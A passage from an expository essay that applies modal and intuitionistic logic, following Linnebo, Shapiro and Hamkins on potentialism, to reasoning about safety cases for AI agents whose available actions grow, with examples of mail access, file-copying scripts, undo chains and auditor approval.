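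The proof relies on translated claims never changing their truth value. For example, suppose an agent can reach a stage v at which it has an action that exports files, so ◇∃x Exports(x) is true now. If the agent instead reaches a stage u without that action, then by convergence u and v have a common later stage. The export action is still in the domain there, and by stability it still exports files, so the claim is also true at u. Because this works for every translated claim, we can leave out □ and ◇, reason in ordinary classical logic, and put them back at the end.

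Hamkins and Linnebo (2017), in *The Modal Logic of Set-Theoretic Potentialism and the Potentialist Maximality Principles*, relate this to a limit structure that contains everything from all the stages. If every stage can grow to include any given member of the limit, an ordinary claim is true in the limit exactly when its translation is true at the stages. In *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018), Hamkins argues that convergent potentialism is therefore close to the classical view, because everything in the limit will eventually appear.

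Linnebo and Shapiro reply that the two views differ on whether there is a complete list. A list keeps the same members while the domain grows, so no stage has a list that will always contain everything. If an agent never stops gaining actions, a company can write a policy for "any action that uses the network", but it can never approve a complete list of those actions. Someone who thinks all the actions already exist has no reason to deny that there is such a list.

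Stability is a stronger assumption than heredity, because it also requires that a basic fact that does not hold never comes to hold later. "Contains a network call" is stable if each version of a file is a separate action. "Has been shown to be safe" satisfies heredity but is not stable, since an auditor may first show a skill to be safe tomorrow. To use the theorem, the company should state its claims in terms of what the actions do.

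A second theorem, the *intuitionistic mirroring theorem*, uses intuitionistic logic for both the ordinary and the modal claims, and also assumes that one can decide whether each basic fact holds. Together, the two theorems show that when developments converge, growth doesn't determine which logic the ordinary claims obey. They obey classical logic if the modal claims do, and intuitionistic logic if the modal claims obey only that.

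### Developments that cannot be rejoined

In the four-stage model, the basic facts are stable, because no action changes its status after it arrives. But developments do not converge, because no stage follows both s₂, which has mail and bank access, and s₃, which has the script.

This makes it unsafe to leave out the modal operators. At s₀, both of these claims are true:

- ◇∃x Sends(x): the assistant can acquire an action that sends mail.
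- ◇∃y Copies(y): the assistant can acquire an action that copies files to an outside server.

Without the operators, the claims are "some action sends mail" and "some action copies files". Classical logic lets us combine them into "there are an action that sends mail and an action that copies files". The translation of this conclusion is

◇∃x ◇∃y (Sends(x) ∧ Copies(y)),

which is false at s₀, because no stage has both actions. An auditor who made this inference might accept the script on the grounds that the assistant could email the owner whenever it ran. In fact, an assistant that has the script can never send that email.

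Linnebo and Shapiro give an everyday example of the same problem. Someone with enough flour and eggs for bread or a cake can make either, but making the bread may use up the ingredients for the cake. They set such cases aside because constructing a mathematical object uses nothing up. Such cases are probably common for agents. A company may be able to afford only one of two tools, or a setting may be irreversible.

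One solution is to keep using classical logic but write out every □ and ◇. Brauer, in *The Modal Logic of Potential Infinity*, explains that the right modal logic is S4.2 if the possible expansions converge and S4 if they branch. Brauer, Linnebo and Shapiro, in *Divergent Potentialism*, combine Beth's and Kripke's semantics to analyse possibilities that one can realise separately but not together. They add a notion of inevitability, which suits claims about what will happen whichever branch the agent takes.

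The company could also make the branches meet by letting the assistant write scripts after it gets mail access, but it shouldn't give up the safety guarantee at s₁ just to simplify the logic.

### Separating new actions from settled truths

Linnebo's 2026 system has one modality for generating objects and another for settling truths:

- □ᴳA means that A holds throughout everything one can generate with the means now available, and ◇ᴳA means that one can generate a stage where A holds.
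- □ᴰA means that A is settled, so it holds however things develop.

For the assistant, generation includes building a skill from tools it already has. Other developments include the owner connecting a new tool and an auditor establishing a fact.

The system has two rules that connect the modalities. Under the first, □ᴰA → □ᴳA, whatever is settled holds throughout all available generation. Under the second, ◇ᴳ□ᴰA → □ᴰ◇ᴳA, if one can generate something that settles A, this remains possible however things develop, because the means of generation are never lost. New means may also appear, as when the owner connects a tool that the assistant can use in its skills.

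Linnebo calls the converse of the first rule *Reverse Subsumption*:

□ᴳA → □ᴰA.

Under Reverse Subsumption, whatever holds of everything that can be generated from the available actions is already settled. Suppose an assistant can read invoices and draft emails, and can build any sequence of these actions. Then "No action makes a payment" holds of everything it can build. But if the owner may later connect the assistant to the bank, the claim is not settled, and Reverse Subsumption fails.

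If Reverse Subsumption holds, the two modalities coincide. Generation converges because using one option never removes another, so the reasoning behind the classical mirroring theorem applies. Each translated claim is either permanently true or permanently false. Every question about the agent's possible actions therefore has a fixed answer, even if nobody knows it, and classical logic applies.

For the assistant, this would require the company to rule out every new source of actions, for example by permanently blocking tool installation. The library could still grow forever, since the assistant could keep building longer skills. But if "safe" means "shown to be safe", blocking installation is not enough, because an auditor could still establish new facts about skills the assistant already has.

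A company that cannot block all new tools may still use classical logic for part of the domain. Linnebo follows Weyl in calling a property *extensionally definite* if it is already settled that the means now available can generate everything that will ever have the property. "Natural number" is an example, because counting up by one reaches every number and no other way of making numbers will appear. "Skill built only from reading and drafting" is plausibly another, but "tool the owner may connect" is not. An auditor can therefore reason classically about the skills and intuitionistically about the tools. If each skill either leaks data or doesn't, the auditor may conclude that either some skill leaks data or none does, without learning which.

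Linnebo also gives principles for when definiteness is preserved, most of which can be proved in intuitionistic logic from the definitions alone. For example, adding one particular object to a definite range leaves it definite, assuming one can always tell whether two objects are the same. So connecting one known bank tool is no obstacle to classical logic, but the possibility of connecting tools that nobody has specified is.

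### An endless chain of remedies

Suppose an agent starts with an action a₀. It then writes a₁, which undoes only a₀, then a₂, which undoes only a₁, and so on. At stage n, its domain is a₀, …, aₙ.

We might expect this model to force "every action can be undone", or

∀x ∃y Undoes(y, x).

Under Kripke's rules, no stage forces "every action can be undone". At stage n, the agent can undo every action except aₙ, whose remedy appears only at stage n + 1. Because every stage has such an exception, every stage even forces "not every action can be undone". Cases like this are behind Linnebo's objection that Kripke's rule for "there is" requires examples to exist already.

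In the revised semantics, the rules for the quantifiers are:

- **There is:** s ⊩ ∃x A(x) if one can generate, from s, a stage t with an action a in D(t) such that t ⊩ A(a).
- **For all:** s ⊩ ∀x A(x) if t ⊩ A(a) for every later stage t, however it comes about, and every action a in D(t).

As before, "if" means "if and only if".

Suppose the agent can write each remedy by itself, and let aₖ be any action in the domain of stage m. If k is less than m, that domain already contains the remedy aₖ₊₁. If k equals m, the agent can generate stage m + 1, whose domain contains the remedy. So stage m forces "aₖ can be undone". This holds for every action at every stage, so every stage forces "every action can be undone".

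Intuitionistic logic is also the logic of the revised semantics, so switching to that semantics does not change which inferences are valid in all models. But it can change which claims a particular model forces. In the undo chain, the only possible development is that the agent writes the next remedy, so the two modalities coincide. Classical logic therefore holds in the chain under the revised rules, even though the agent never stops gaining actions.

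An ordinary Kripke model is the special case in which the only thing one can generate from a stage is the stage itself. Using Kripke's rule for a safety claim therefore means counting only the remedies the agent already has.

### Relying on remedies not yet acquired

A safety case may sometimes rely on a remedy that the agent does not have yet, but only if the agent will still be able to create it when it is needed. This condition fails in the four-stage model, where the assistant can write a script at s₀ but not after the company connects the mail account. If the script were a tool for restoring deleted files, a safety case written at s₀ could not rely on it, because an ordinary decision about email would stop the assistant from writing it.

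Switching the agent off causes the same problem. If the company may stop the agent at any stage n of the undo chain, the model needs another stage after n, where the agent has the same actions but can't generate more. At that stage, aₙ has no remedy and never will. Since "for all" covers this stage too, no stage forces "every action can be undone", even under the revised rules. A company that wants to be able to switch off its agent therefore needs someone else who can create the last remedy.

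The remedy may also need approval. If an auditor must check every new skill before anyone may run it, the relevant claim is "for every action, there is an approved action that undoes it". The revised rules do not force this claim, because the agent can write the remedy but cannot approve it. The rules could force it if an automatic check were always available and certain to approve a correct remedy.

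The remedy also has to be ready in time, which neither semantics can express. Suppose the bank allows the company to recall a payment within 24 hours, the assistant needs one hour to write a recall skill, and the auditor needs up to eight hours to check it. On a normal working day, nine hours may be soon enough. But if the assistant makes a mistaken payment on Friday evening and the auditor returns on Monday, the recall period will have ended before the auditor can check the skill. The safety case has to include a timetable, and someone has to be responsible for starting the work, because the revised rule requires only that the agent can create the remedy, not that it will.

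Even if all of these conditions are met, the newest action in the chain always lacks a remedy. This may be acceptable for moving files between folders, where a delay does little harm. For payments or the release of confidential data, the company should require the remedy to be in place before the agent gets the action. An agent can also acquire two actions that undo each other, such as archiving and restoring an invoice, at the same time. If all its actions come in such pairs, the agent satisfies "every action can be undone" under Kripke's own rule.

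### Choosing a logic for a particular agent

Intuitionistic logic is appropriate for claims about what people have established, even when the agent has a fixed set of tools. For claims about what the actions do, the choice of logic depends on how the agent can develop.

| What the claim concerns | How the agent can develop | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| What people have established | In any way | Intuitionistic logic |
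| What the actions do | It builds from a fixed set of tools, and no development rules out another | Classical logic, without modal operators |
| What the actions could do in any possible future, taking the range of futures as fixed | Some developments rule out others | Classical modal logic, with □ and ◇ written out |
| What the present situation already settles | People may connect tools that nobody has specified | Intuitionistic logic |

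When a model branches, the modeller should ask whether the branches represent different things that could happen or only different things that someone could find out. Incurvati discusses this distinction for set theory, where one may not know whether a certain kind of number exists even if the answer is already fixed. Suppose a supplier will not reveal whether an agent's tool keeps copies of invoices. For all the auditor knows, an investigation could show either that it does or that it doesn't, so a model of what the auditor may learn has a branch for each result, and no later state is reachable from both. But the tool already either keeps copies or doesn't, so an engineer may still reason classically about what it does.

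The owner's future choice between two suppliers is different because both outcomes are still possible. The appropriate logic then depends on what the company wants to claim. If it takes the range of possible choices as fixed and asks what could happen under each, it can use classical modal logic. If it wants to claim only what the present situation settles, it should use intuitionistic logic.

One company may need more than one logic. It can argue classically about the skills its assistant builds from reading and drafting, write out the modal operators when comparing the mail account with the script, and use intuitionistic logic for tools from suppliers it hasn't chosen yet. If it is unsure whether a range is definite, intuitionistic logic is safer because its proofs are also valid classically. The choice makes no difference to some arguments, such as the earlier one about admission checks,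 but it matters when a proof starts from "either some future tool will leak data or none will" or a similar step and argues from each case separately.
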